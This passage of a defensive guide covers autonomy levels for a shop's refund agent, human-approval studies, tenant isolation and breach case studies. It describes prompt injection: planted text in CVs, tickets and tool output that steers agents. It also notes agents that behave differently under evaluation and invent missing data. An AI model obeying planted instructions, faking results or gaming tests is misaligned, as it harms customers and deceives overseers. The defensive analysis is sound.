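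The shop gives the agent more agency by adding the refund tool, and more autonomy by letting it issue refunds of up to $50 without asking. An agent that prepares refunds for an employee to approve has agency but little autonomy. One that searches transactions all night for signs of fraud, and can only report what it finds, has a lot of autonomy but little agency.

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four scopes and illustrates each with an agent that arranges meetings.

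| Scope | What the agent may do | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Read and advise when a person asks | Finds times when everyone is free, but cannot book |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Prepare changes, each of which a person must approve | Proposes a time and asks before it sends invitations |
| 3. Supervised agency | Make changes within set limits once a person has started the task | Picks the best time and sends the invitations |
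| 4. Full agency | Start tasks itself and carry them out | Reads in the meeting notes that people agreed to meet next week, finds a time and invites them |

The step from scope 2 to scope 3 matters most for write access. Under AWS's test, an agent that can make even one change nobody has specifically approved belongs in scope 3 or higher. The shop's refund agent is therefore in at least scope 3, even though an employee approves every refund over $50.

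Whether it belongs in scope 4 is less clear. If it starts work whenever a ticket arrives, it is acting at the request of a customer, not an employee, and customers have no authority over the shop's money. The scope is also a poor guide to how much the shop could lose, since an agent that can refund $5 and one that can refund $5,000 may both be in scope 3.

### Does a read-only agent have "no agency"?

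In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article for the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, Huang (2025) argues that the name of scope 1 is misleading. A read-only agent still decides what to search for, which sources to open and how to combine the results. It can gather personal data that nobody meant it to see, or reveal a secret by putting together facts that are harmless on their own. Huang would call the scope "Read-Only Limited Agency".

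Huang is right about the name "no agency". EchoLeak showed that an assistant can leak confidential data without any tool for changing records, and a manager who reads "no agency" on a form might reasonably skip the checks that would catch such a leak. AWS could reply that it means agency to change things, and that it describes scope 1 agents as following fixed paths. But by that description, many read-only agents do not fit in scope 1. The shop's first agent, for example, could decide to search again under a different customer number.

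Huang's second objection is more useful. The four scopes form a single line on which agency and autonomy rise together, so a fraud-detection agent that runs continuously but can only read has no proper place. Huang replaces the line with a grid. One side has three levels of access (read-only, write-only, and both), and the other has three levels of autonomy. (Huang calls the second side "agency", which is the reverse of AWS's usage.)

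The grid's risk score, which multiplies the two levels (each numbered from 1 to 3), does not work well. The read-only fraud agent with high autonomy gets 1 × 3 = 3, while a write-only agent that needs approval for each change gets 2 × 1 = 2, yet Huang describes the fraud agent as less risky. The grid describes an agent well, but the shop should estimate possible losses from the agent's actual limits, as in the earlier calculation.

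### What 400 approvals a day would cost

Scope 2, with an employee approving every refund, would require nearly two full-time employees if each review took two minutes, though it might seem the safest arrangement. Two minutes is enough to open the order and look at the courier's tracking page. At that rate, 400 refunds a day take 800 minutes, or 13 hours and 20 minutes.

At $25 an hour, reviewing every refund would cost about $333 a day. If one refund in a hundred is wrong, a perfect reviewer would prevent four wrong refunds a day, worth at most 4 × $50 = $200. Counting only ordinary errors, reviewing every refund costs more than it saves.

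Reviewing only refunds above a set value reduces the work. Suppose that the threshold is $30, that 60 of the 400 refunds exceed it, and that errors are equally common at every refund size. The last row of the table uses the payment system's limit of 500 refunds in 24 hours.

| | No review up to $50 | Review over $30 | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews a day | 0 | 60 | 400 |
| Time a day | None | 2 hours | 13 hours 20 minutes |
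| Wrong refunds that reach a reviewer, out of four a day | 0 | 0.6 on average | 4 |
| Most the agent can pay out in 24 hours without review | $25,000 | $15,000 | $0 |

The threshold saves 11 hours and 20 minutes a day compared with full review, but it misses 3.4 of the four wrong refunds. Its main benefit is lowering the worst case by $10,000 a day. It doesn't stop a fraudster who knows the threshold and asks for $29, or ten small refunds to the same customer. The caps per customer and per hour suggested earlier would limit both without taking up anyone's time.

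The shop could also check a random sample of the small refunds after the agent has paid them. Checking 20 a day would take 40 minutes. If a fault raised the error rate from 1% to 20%, the sample would contain at least two wrong refunds on 93% of days. At the normal rate this would happen on fewer than 2% of days, so two errors in one sample would be a good reason to stop the agent and investigate.

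### How well people review requests

These figures assume that a reviewer recognises a wrong refund on seeing it. Experiments suggest that reviewers often miss much more obvious problems.

The largest study is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, a model that screens each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

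Adding a human reviewer to the automated check would have helped very little, because the testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check let through.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing permission requests with its own check. The testers also had little to lose because they were not working on their own code, and employees protecting their company's money might do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

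Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice that an attacker has taken control of the agent they are using. Their 303 participants did realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate with an agent manipulated by a hidden note in a CV. With a single warning at the start, participants noticed something odd in 8.6% of cases. The rate was 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. People with technical expertise did slightly worse than the others under all three warnings. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people but lists 183, 60 and 60 in its results, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low overall rate.

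Incident reports suggest that many people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

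More review can even make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who pays less attention as requests pile up, and found that sending every action for approval was not the safest policy. The result comes from a model rather than from observing people, but it matches the decline among Anthropic's testers. An attacker could also tire reviewers out deliberately, and Google DeepMind expects such attacks, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). At the shop, someone could send 200 strange but harmless tickets on a Friday afternoon, followed by a fraudulent one.

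### Do fewer, clearer requests help?

The usual reply is that these requests are badly designed, and that people do better with fewer and clearer ones. Anthropic's usage data gives this some support. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts, so they clearly read the plans. However, people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the approach, and most of the single actions were probably harmless.

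*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on clarity. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who does not know where the file came from.

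Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
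| The same facts, arranged to show the overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Arranging the facts well may have reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The last display made no difference when the problem depended on several earlier steps. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half the requests they saw were unsafe. In real use, where nearly all requests are legitimate, reviewers would probably be less alert.

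A clearer display can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesigned record of an agent's steps on 12 people. Participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Evidence that fewer approval requests help is even weaker. Huang and AWS both want to reserve approval for high-risk actions, which saves time but does not guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

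One group had to decide whether to approve each of the 18 actions, and approved 40.3% of the seven excessive ones. A second group saw only ten actions a model had picked out, including all seven excessive ones, and approved 46.1% of the excessive ones. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they saw.

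Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which counted as excessive because nobody had requested it. The comparison with the third group is also imperfect because its members saw only what their own rules sent them, and Yan recruited some of them later. Still, neither of the groups with fewer requests did better than the group that approved everything.

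This suggests that the shop should use fixed limits and automated checks for routine refunds, and send the approver only a few requests, with the evidence attached. A request for a $900 refund should show the order, the courier's tracking record and the customer's earlier refunds, all taken from the shop's own systems rather than from the agent. The approval should cover only that refund.

### What 300 clean trials can show

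Before switching the agent on, the shop might test it on 300 tickets. Suppose it handles all 300 correctly. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an agent handles about 300 trial refunds without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 1%. An agent with a higher error rate would pass this test less than one time in twenty. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound.) At a shop where the agent handles 400 refunds a day, a 1% error rate means four wrong refunds a day on average. To lower the bound to one a day, the shop would need about 1,200 trials without an error.

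The calculation holds only if the trials are independent. If the shop wrote 30 tickets and made ten versions of each by changing names and amounts, the agent might get all ten versions right for the same reason. In the worst case, the test counts as only 30 trials, and the bound rises to nearly 10%, or about 38 wrong refunds a day. Hossain and colleagues give this warning about their own work, in which 240 test cases came from five variants of each template.

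The bound means very little under attack, because it applies to tickets like those in the test, and an attacker looks for tickets that are different. Suppose a phrase that appears in one in a million ordinary tickets makes the agent approve any refund. The chance of seeing it in 300 trials is about 0.03%, so the agent would almost certainly pass the test. But an attacker who finds the phrase can put it in every ticket they send.

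An update also invalidates the result, because the 300 trials were run on an agent the shop no longer uses. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* notes that any change to the model, the prompt or the tools can introduce new kinds of failure, so the shop has to test again. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, so even an unchanged agent could do worse on real tickets than on test ones.

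### Widening and withdrawing access

AWS recommends that agents earn autonomy one type of operation at a time. For each decision, the organisation records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the agent does well for long enough, the organisation stops requiring advance approval for that operation and reviews it afterwards. It may later drop routine review too, but it can require approval again at any time. Some limits should be permanent, because certain outcomes would be unacceptable no matter how good the agent's record is.

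The weak point is the record of what people decided. If an employee approves 97% of requests out of habit, the record will suggest that people nearly always agree with the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval of permission requests may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving, not growing trust. The shop could avoid the problem by having a second employee decide a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's recommendation.

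In Huang's sample timetable, an agent spends its first year read-only with growing autonomy, gets write access with some supervision after 12 months, and works fully autonomously from month 18. The timetable omits the stage where AWS advises organisations to begin, in which the agent can read and write but a person approves nearly everything. The number of months an agent has run is also a poor measure of how much evidence there is about its performance. The shop's agent handles 300 refunds in 18 hours, while an agent that renews annual contracts might not handle 300 renewals in a year.

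A rule based on evidence might start with the agent proposing refunds for an employee to issue. Someone who has not seen the agent's proposal checks each case. After 1,200 cases without an error, the agent may issue refunds of up to $20, and after another 1,200, up to $50. Larger refunds always need approval.

Withdrawing access should be much quicker than widening it. The engineer on call can return the agent to only proposing refunds at any time, on suspicion alone. Huang's conditions for restoring its powers include finding the cause, testing the agent at the lower level, improving the monitoring and getting approval from the head of security. A false alarm then delays some refunds, while missing a real problem could cost the shop $25,000 a day.

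### Are agents ready for sensitive work?

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, written by six agencies, advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Until standards and testing improve, it recommends putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". It also suggests asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

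Their main reason is that nobody can yet test agents reliably. Small changes in wording can alter the results of an evaluation, and tests only partly reproduce real conditions. They also point out that rules written for human employees do not always work for agents, and that an agent can act faster than people can monitor it.

OpenAI recommends what it calls governed autonomy, in which an organisation starts with a narrow purpose, enforces limits outside the model, and expands the agent's powers as it gathers evidence that the limits work. On this view, the shop does not need to predict everything the agent might do, because the payment system will block the 501st refund. OpenAI also argues that excessive restrictions can be unsafe, because frustrated employees may turn to unsupervised agents.

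Both sides have interests. OpenAI sells models and agents, and earns more when customers use them for more work. The agencies, which protect governments and critical infrastructure, would face criticism after a serious breach but gain nothing when an agent saves a shop two salaries. AWS, which also sells agent services, writes that the benefits clearly outweigh the risks in many domains and that rapid adoption confirms this, but adoption shows only that buyers expect a benefit.

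The two positions are closer than they first appear, because both call for phased deployment, enforced limits and human approval of high-impact actions. The agencies are also not entirely consistent about which tasks agents should do. They write "only" low-risk tasks in the introduction to their guidance but "beginning with" them in the conclusion, and they explain how to supervise agents that delete critical records, which is not a low-risk task.

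The agencies' advice and OpenAI's approach still differ on the refund agent. It reads customers' addresses and moves money, so the strict version of the agencies' advice would probably rule it out. OpenAI's approach would allow it with a $50 limit, a daily cap and someone on call.

Several kinds of evidence could help settle the question:

- How often agents with enforced limits cause harm per thousand actions, compared with employees who do the same work
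- Whether an agent's results in testing predict its error rate in real use
- Whether independent attackers, given enough time, can cause more harm than the limits were supposed to allow
- Whether organisations that restrict agents end up with more unapproved ones

The agencies would lose their main reason for caution if tests predicted real error rates and the limits held under attack. But if agents passed tests and then did much worse in use, the evidence on which OpenAI plans to base expansion would be unreliable.

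Very little of this evidence exists. The closest is Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, and flagged sessions are not typical. Both groups also used an agent, so the comparison cannot show whether using one made the work safer.

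Until there is better evidence, whether to let an agent write should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A refund agent with strict limits is a reasonable risk because the shop can cap its losses in advance and recover some of the money. A hospital that lets an agent change prescriptions cannot cap the harm in the same way, so it should follow the agencies' advice.

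## Keeping tenants apart on a shared agent platform

A tenant is a customer, department or team whose data and agents must stay apart from those of others on the same platform. The word comes from software companies that serve many customers from one system. Google Cloud gives an example of tenants within one company, a retailer whose electronics and home goods divisions each have their own support agent, warranties and return policies.

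Suppose the online shop's 40 agents are spread across these two divisions and six other departments. The divisions have the same owner, but an electronics employee has no reason to read complaints from home goods customers. Even where nothing is secret, an agent that quotes the wrong division's return policy misleads the customer.

AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* defines tenant isolation as the policies and strategies that ensure one tenant cannot access another's resources.

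### Isolation and authorisation

Authorisation controls which operations an agent may perform, but an agent can pass every check on the operation and still act on the wrong tenant's data. Preventing this requires isolation, which limits whose data the agent may act on.

For example, if both divisions number their orders from 1, each has an order 1182. Suppose the electronics agent needs to refund a customer for a lost parcel. It has a valid credential, permission to refund up to $50 and a manager's approval to refund $40 on order 1182. If the payment system looks up the order by number alone, it may pay a home goods customer instead. Commit-time authorisation would prevent this only if the approval named the division as well as the order.

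Precise permissions keep tenants apart only in components that check them. A payment system does, so a permission to refund "electronics orders up to $50" would stop an agent from refunding anything else. But a shared platform also has components that handle data without checking permissions, such as a cache that returns stored answers or a folder where several agents' code runs. These components need their own isolation.

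### Where tenants can mix

| Place | How tenants mix | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | One key opens every tenant's records, so a mistake or theft can affect all of them | A short-lived credential for one tenant |
| Retrieval index | A search returns the closest text, whoever owns it | A separate index, or a filter that the search service always applies |
| Agent memory | A note from one tenant's session loads in another's | Separate memory for each tenant |
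| Cache | Two tenants ask the same question, and the second gets the first one's answer | The tenant's identifier in the label of each stored answer |
| Code execution | One agent's code changes files that another agent's code uses | A fresh sandbox for each session |
| Tool server | The server uses its own broad access for every request | A credential that the server obtains for the tenant behind the request |
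| Logs | Staff looking into one tenant's fault can read other tenants' conversations | Access by tenant, with personal data masked |
| Messages between agents | The receiving agent cannot tell which tenant a message concerns | A signed tenant identifier that the receiving software checks |

A retrieval index usually stores each passage as a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. The two divisions' return policies probably have similar wording, so a search for one will tend to also return the other. AWS News' *Building multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) lists two options: a separate database for each tenant, or a shared one that filters passages by a tenant label.

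The filter has to run before the search picks its results. If the search picks the ten closest passages and eight belong to home goods, removing those eight leaves the electronics agent with only two, and the passage it needs may have been eleventh. Sending all ten to the model with an instruction to ignore the other division would be worse, because nothing enforces that instruction.

An agent's memory can carry rules as well as facts from one tenant to another. Suppose the home goods division refunds late parcels without checking the courier's records, and an agent that serves both home goods and electronics saves a note about this. If the note loads in an electronics session, the agent may skip a check that electronics requires. AWS's *Introducing and applying tenant context* describes agents with separate memory, knowledge, tools and guardrails for each tenant, but adds that not every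 part needs to be separate.

A cache saves money by storing an answer and returning it when someone asks the same question again. If the cache labels answers by the question alone, a home goods employee who asks "Which customers complained this week?" may get the list for electronics. Some caches also match questions that are worded differently but have similar meanings. Adding the tenant's identifier to the label keeps one tenant from getting another's answers, though a junior employee could still get an answer stored for their manager. The simplest remedy is not to cache answers that contain customer data.

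Logs are harder to separate, because the platform team needs to see patterns across departments. An attack on eight departments may look like one odd event in each. Google Cloud suggests alerts that reveal problems without giving staff access to sensitive data. Staff will occasionally have to read the conversations, and the platform should record each time they do.

When one organisation owns all the agents, a signed token can carry the tenant's identity from each agent to the next. AWS points out that this becomes difficult when agents belong to different companies, because each company has its own way of identifying users and tenants. If the shop's agent asks a courier's agent about a parcel, the courier has to work out which of its own customers the request concerns.

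One tenant can also harm others without any data crossing between them, by using up capacity they share. Engineers call this the noisy neighbour problem. Suppose all the shop's agents share a model service that accepts 600 requests a minute. If the marketing department starts a job that sends 590, everyone else has ten left. A limit for each tenant prevents this. But a limit only at the platform's entrance may not be enough, because an agent can turn one request into hundreds of model and tool calls. AWS therefore recommends considering limits at the model, memory and tools too.

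### One request through the platform

An electronics employee asks the support agent to settle the lost parcel on order 1182. In Google Cloud's design, the request first passes through security filters. A portal then verifies the employee's identity and device, identifies their business unit and looks up the matching tenant in a registry. The portal passes the request to that tenant's agent, which can use only the resources that a policy allows. To look up a fact, the agent calls a tool server connected to the tenant's data. Another filter masks personal data in the answer before the employee sees it.

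The shop has to check the employee's division at several points along this route.

| Step | Check | If the check is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | The portal takes the division from the verified login | Someone can get another division's agent by claiming to work there |
| Routing | The chosen agent belongs to that division | The wrong agent answers, under the wrong policy |
| Memory and retrieval | Every lookup is limited to the division | Home goods data enters the context window |
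| Tool call | The tool server obtains a credential for electronics only | The payment system cannot tell which division the refund is for |
| Refund | The payment system confirms that the order belongs to the division in the credential | The payment system may refund the wrong order 1182 |
| Reply | The platform labels the log and any cached answer with the division | Another division may later see the answer |

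Suppose the tool server skips its check and uses one general key for all refunds. The agent asks for $40 on order 1182. The payment system finds the home goods order first and pays that customer. The electronics customer gets nothing, but the agent receives a message that the refund succeeded and closes the case. A more capable model would not have prevented this, because the agent made no mistake.

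A routing error would do less damage if the later checks still worked. The home goods agent might quote the wrong policy, but it could refund only electronics orders because the credential would still come from the employee's login.

A missing retrieval check is harder to make up for later. Once another division's text is in the context window, only an output filter can keep it from reaching the employee. A filter that looks for card numbers will not catch a supplier's price that belongs to the home goods division.

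The platform's code, not the model, should supply the tenant's identifier at every step, just as the shop's code supplies the order number for a refund. HKU SPACE's *Implementing tenant isolation using Agents for Amazon Bedrock in a multi-tenant environment* reproduces an AWS design in which ordinary code generates credentials limited to one tenant and passes them to the agent service along with the tenant's and user's identifiers.

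The shop can test the separation between tenants from end to end with two invented departments. It puts a unique phrase in each department's documents, memory and customer records, signs in as one department, and searches the answers and logs for the other's phrase. It should repeat the test after every change to the platform, because a new tool or cache may lack the filter the old ones had.

### Separate, shared and mixed deployments

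AWS's *Agent deployment models* describes three arrangements. In a silo, each tenant has its own agents and computing resources. In a pool, all tenants share them. A hybrid combines the two, for instance by giving each tenant its own copy of one agent while all tenants share two others.

The table compares these for the shop's eight departments. Each copy of the platform is assumed to cost $500 a month to run, excluding usage charges. In the mixture, the two departments with the most sensitive data each have their own copy, and the other six share one.

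| | Separate | Shared | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per month | 8 × $500 = $4,000 | $500 | 3 × $500 = $1,500 |
| Strength | A missing filter exposes nothing from other departments, because their data is elsewhere | One missing filter can expose all eight departments | Strong for the two separate departments, weaker among the other six |
| Recovery | The shop can stop or restore one department alone, but must repair a common bug eight times | One repair covers everyone, but a shutdown may stop everyone too | Depends on whether the fault is in a separate or a shared part |

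Restoring data is especially awkward in a shared deployment. If an agent corrupts the electronics records, the shop has to pick those records out of last night's backup and restore only them, because restoring the whole common database would erase a day's work in the other seven departments.

Google Cloud's design gives each business unit its own project, a separate container for its agents, data and permissions, but all units share a portal and a central hub for security and logging. The units can also share a model service, which costs less than separate ones but needs a limit for each unit.

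Tool servers can also be separate or shared. Google Cloud recommends a separate server for sensitive data and a shared one for systems that everyone uses, such as expense reporting. A shared server needs the identity of the person behind each request, because otherwise it can become a confused deputy.

Google Cloud's full design checks for planted instructions and sensitive data both in the central routing hub and inside each tenant's project. One of its suggestions for saving money is to keep only the hub's filter. This deserves caution because a planted instruction in a customer's ticket enters through a tool call inside the project, so the hub's filter would not check it before the agent read it.

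Both companies sell the services that their designs use. AWS's *Architect for multi-tenancy and control* calls shared platforms "a business accelerator" and lists lower costs and easier governance as benefits, but gives no figures for either. AWS's *AGENTPERF07-BP01 Design efficient multitenant agent deployment models* describes mixed designs that give premium customers dedicated resources. This makes commercial sense for a software company, but the shop should decide who gets dedicated resources by how much harm a leak would do. For example, its personnel department may need its own copy even if it rarely uses agents.

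### Dialogflow CX: agents that shared a place to run code

Dialogflow CX, a Google service for building chatbots and voice assistants, lets developers add Python code to an agent through a feature called Code Blocks. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) showed that all agents using this feature in the same Google Cloud project ran their code in one shared environment, which Google managed. Someone who could edit one agent could use its code to alter that environment and take control of the others. They could then read conversations and make the agents send messages, such as requests for users to re-enter their passwords.

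An administrator could limit the editing permission to a single agent, but this did not help because the attacker did not need permission to edit the others.

Any organisation that used Code Blocks was potentially at risk, but an attacker needed editing permission. The Hacker News (2026) noted that this requirement narrows the likely attackers to a malicious insider or someone who has taken over a developer's account.

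Varonis knows of no real attacks before Google's fix. But this is weak reassurance, because Google's logs did not record the change and customers could not inspect the environment. An attacker could also have restored the edited agent's original code afterwards, so everything looked normal. Varonis and Google advise customers to review past edits to their agents, and Varonis suggests looking for unusual users, addresses and times.

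Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first update in April 2026 and finished the repair in June.

Giving each tenant its own project, as Google Cloud's reference design does, would have confined an attacker to one tenant's agents. A company that put eight departments in one project and separated them only by editing permissions would not have been protected in this way. The reference design also puts a network perimeter around the organisation's projects to stop data from leaving, but Varonis found that Code Blocks ran outside such a perimeter, with open access to the internet. A customer could therefore have configured the perimeter correctly and still lost data. Organisations should ask a provider which parts of its service run outside the boundaries that customers control.

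### Asana: the right permissions in the wrong organisation

Asana makes software for managing projects. On 1 May 2025 it released an MCP server, which lets AI assistants look up a customer's projects and tasks. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to users at another.

According to Asana's notice to customers, quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), the exposure was limited to the "projects, teams, tasks, and other Asana objects" covered by the user's permissions. This suggests that the server still applied some permissions but did not reliably keep organisations apart. The notice gives no technical cause, so it is unclear which check failed.

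The bug affected about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. It appears to have been present since the feature's release, which would mean data could have been exposed for 34 days. Asana found no sign of an attack, and there is no indication that anyone saw another organisation's data.

Asana found the bug itself, took the server offline and corrected the code, but it didn't notify customers until 16 June, 12 days after the discovery. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) reproduces the company's status updates, which described the shutdown as "maintenance" on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June. Asana asked customers to delete any data that belonged to someone else and offered them logs to check what their users had retrieved. By then, an assistant might have copied such data into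 a report without anyone knowing it came from Asana.

The server came back on 17 June, and each customer had to reconnect by hand. Because the server was shared, everyone who used it lost the service for nearly two weeks.

Asana has since released a new version of the server. Its tokens work only there, so a thief cannot use a stolen token on the rest of Asana. This is a sensible limit, but it would not stop the server from returning the wrong organisation's data.

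### Salesloft Drift: many customers' tokens in one place

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, such as Salesforce. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the security company Mandiant's finding that intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, from March to June 2025. The intruders then got into Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens.

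Between 8 and 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems. The tokens worked without the chat agent, so the attackers didn't have to trick it.

Each customer's Salesforce system was separate from the others, but a single break-in at Salesloft gave attackers access to many of them. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that customers had extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, probably without thinking of it that way. They saw Drift as an approved app inside Salesforce.

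Google told The Hacker News (2025) it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company, published the most detailed account from a victim. The intruders first entered its Salesforce system on 12 August, spent several days studying it, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which the intruders could have used to try to reach Cloudflare's customers too. It replaced all the tokens and found no suspicious use of them.

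Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves were looking for such credentials. Google later confirmed that the thieves had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the Drift tokens on 20 August. Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was a victim, six days after the thieves had finished. Drift's genuine traffic came from a published list of internet addresses, so a customer could have rejected requests from anywhere else, which might have helped sooner. However, intruders inside Drift's cloud might have been able to send requests from the listed addresses.

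Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September, after replacing credentials and improving its logs. Mandiant checked the separation between Drift and Salesloft's main product and found only limited reconnaissance in the latter. The separation therefore seems to have worked, even though the attackers stole the tokens of many Drift customers together.

Encrypting each customer's tokens with a different key is a common defence, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would have worked in the Drift breach. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into Drift's cloud environment or why the tokens were there.

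### How errors spread between agents

Agents can pass each other wrong results even when every tenant's data is in the right place. The Australian Signals Directorate's scenario begins with a small flaw in the software that divides work among planning, retrieval and execution agents. At the shop, the planning agent might split a job into tasks, the retrieval agent might look up orders and deliveries, and the execution agent might issue refunds.

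The flaw makes the planning agent hand out unclear tasks. When the retrieval agent cannot complete one, the planning agent splits it and tries again. If every unclear task leads to two more, ten rounds produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tasks. Each task uses the model and the database, so without per-tenant limits, other departments' agents slow down as well.

Some searches then fail. The retrieval agent invents a plausible delivery status, and the execution agent pays a refund based on it. Later, an agent picks a malicious tool, possibly because of its description. The agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Instructions in the tool's output take over one agent, and the others trust its messages. The trouble began with an ordinary bug, but the attacker can now access sensitive documents.

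The agencies invented this scenario, and it does not show how often such chains occur. But errors can add up even without an attack. If each of the three agents makes a mistake in 2% of cases, the mistakes are independent and nothing catches them, the share of jobs with at least one mistake is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

At 400 refunds a day, that is about 24. Adding a fourth agent to review the result may help less than expected, because a reviewer that sees only the retrieval agent's summary can judge whether the delivery status is plausible but cannot verify it.

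The retrieval agent should therefore pass on the number of the delivery record, so that ordinary code in the execution agent's software can read the record again before the refund. When a search fails, the search tool should return an error code that stops the refund, so that the model cannot replace the missing status with a guess. A cap of, say, five handoffs of a job between agents would have ended the first stage of the scenario after at most 2⁵ = 32 tasks. A person could then look at the unclear job.

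Agents that several tenants share need more care, because they can pass an error from one tenant to another even when the databases keep the tenants' data separate. Suppose all eight departments use one agent to summarise documents. If text planted in a home goods document leads the agent to save a false refund rule in its memory, the rule may appear in a summary for electronics the next day. The shop can prevent this by starting the shared agent with an empty memory for every job and giving it no write access. The departments' own agents should still treat its summaries as they would a customer's ticket, since a summary can repeat an instruction planted in the original document.

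## Common policy and central governance

Some rules on a shared platform work only if they apply to every department. If seven of the shop's eight departments cap the number of handoffs between agents but the eighth does not, its runaway tasks can still use up the shared capacity. Someone therefore has to set such rules once for all 40 agents, and software has to enforce them.

### What the platform decides once

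| Decision | How the shop might settle it | What can happen if each department decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Who may register an agent or tool | A department proposes it and names an owner, and the platform team reviews it | Three departments connect the same unsafe tool, and nobody knows about the other two |
| Which actions need approval | The managers who own the money or data set limits, which departments may tighten | A customer whom one agent turns down gets the refund from another |
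| Where data may go | The head of security keeps a list of permitted destinations | One agent sends out what another protects |
| Who grants exceptions | The rule's owner and the head of security together, with an expiry date | Temporary exceptions become permanent |
| Who can shut something down | Owners can stop their own agents, and the engineer on call can stop any agent or tool | Nobody dares to stop another department's agent |

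*Secure Agentic AI Frameworks* (Aurelius and Vitruvius) argues that business owners, not developers, should decide what agents may do without approval, because agents otherwise end up with full autonomy. This is plausible, since a developer whose job is to get a shop's refund agent working has little reason to add an approval step that slows it down, and may not know how large a loss the shop can bear.

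### Registry, gateway and policy decision point

A registry is the authoritative list of approved agents and tools, with an owner for each. A policy decision point is the central service that determines whether a given agent may take a given action. A gateway is software that every call from an agent to a tool passes through, and it enforces these decisions.

Aurelius and Vitruvius would record each tool's owner, risk rating, data classification, approved uses and permitted agents. The entry for a refund tool might name the head of support as owner, give the tool a high risk rating, and list the two support agents that may call it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers publish malicious tools with names similar to legitimate ones, so each entry should also record the tool's exact source.

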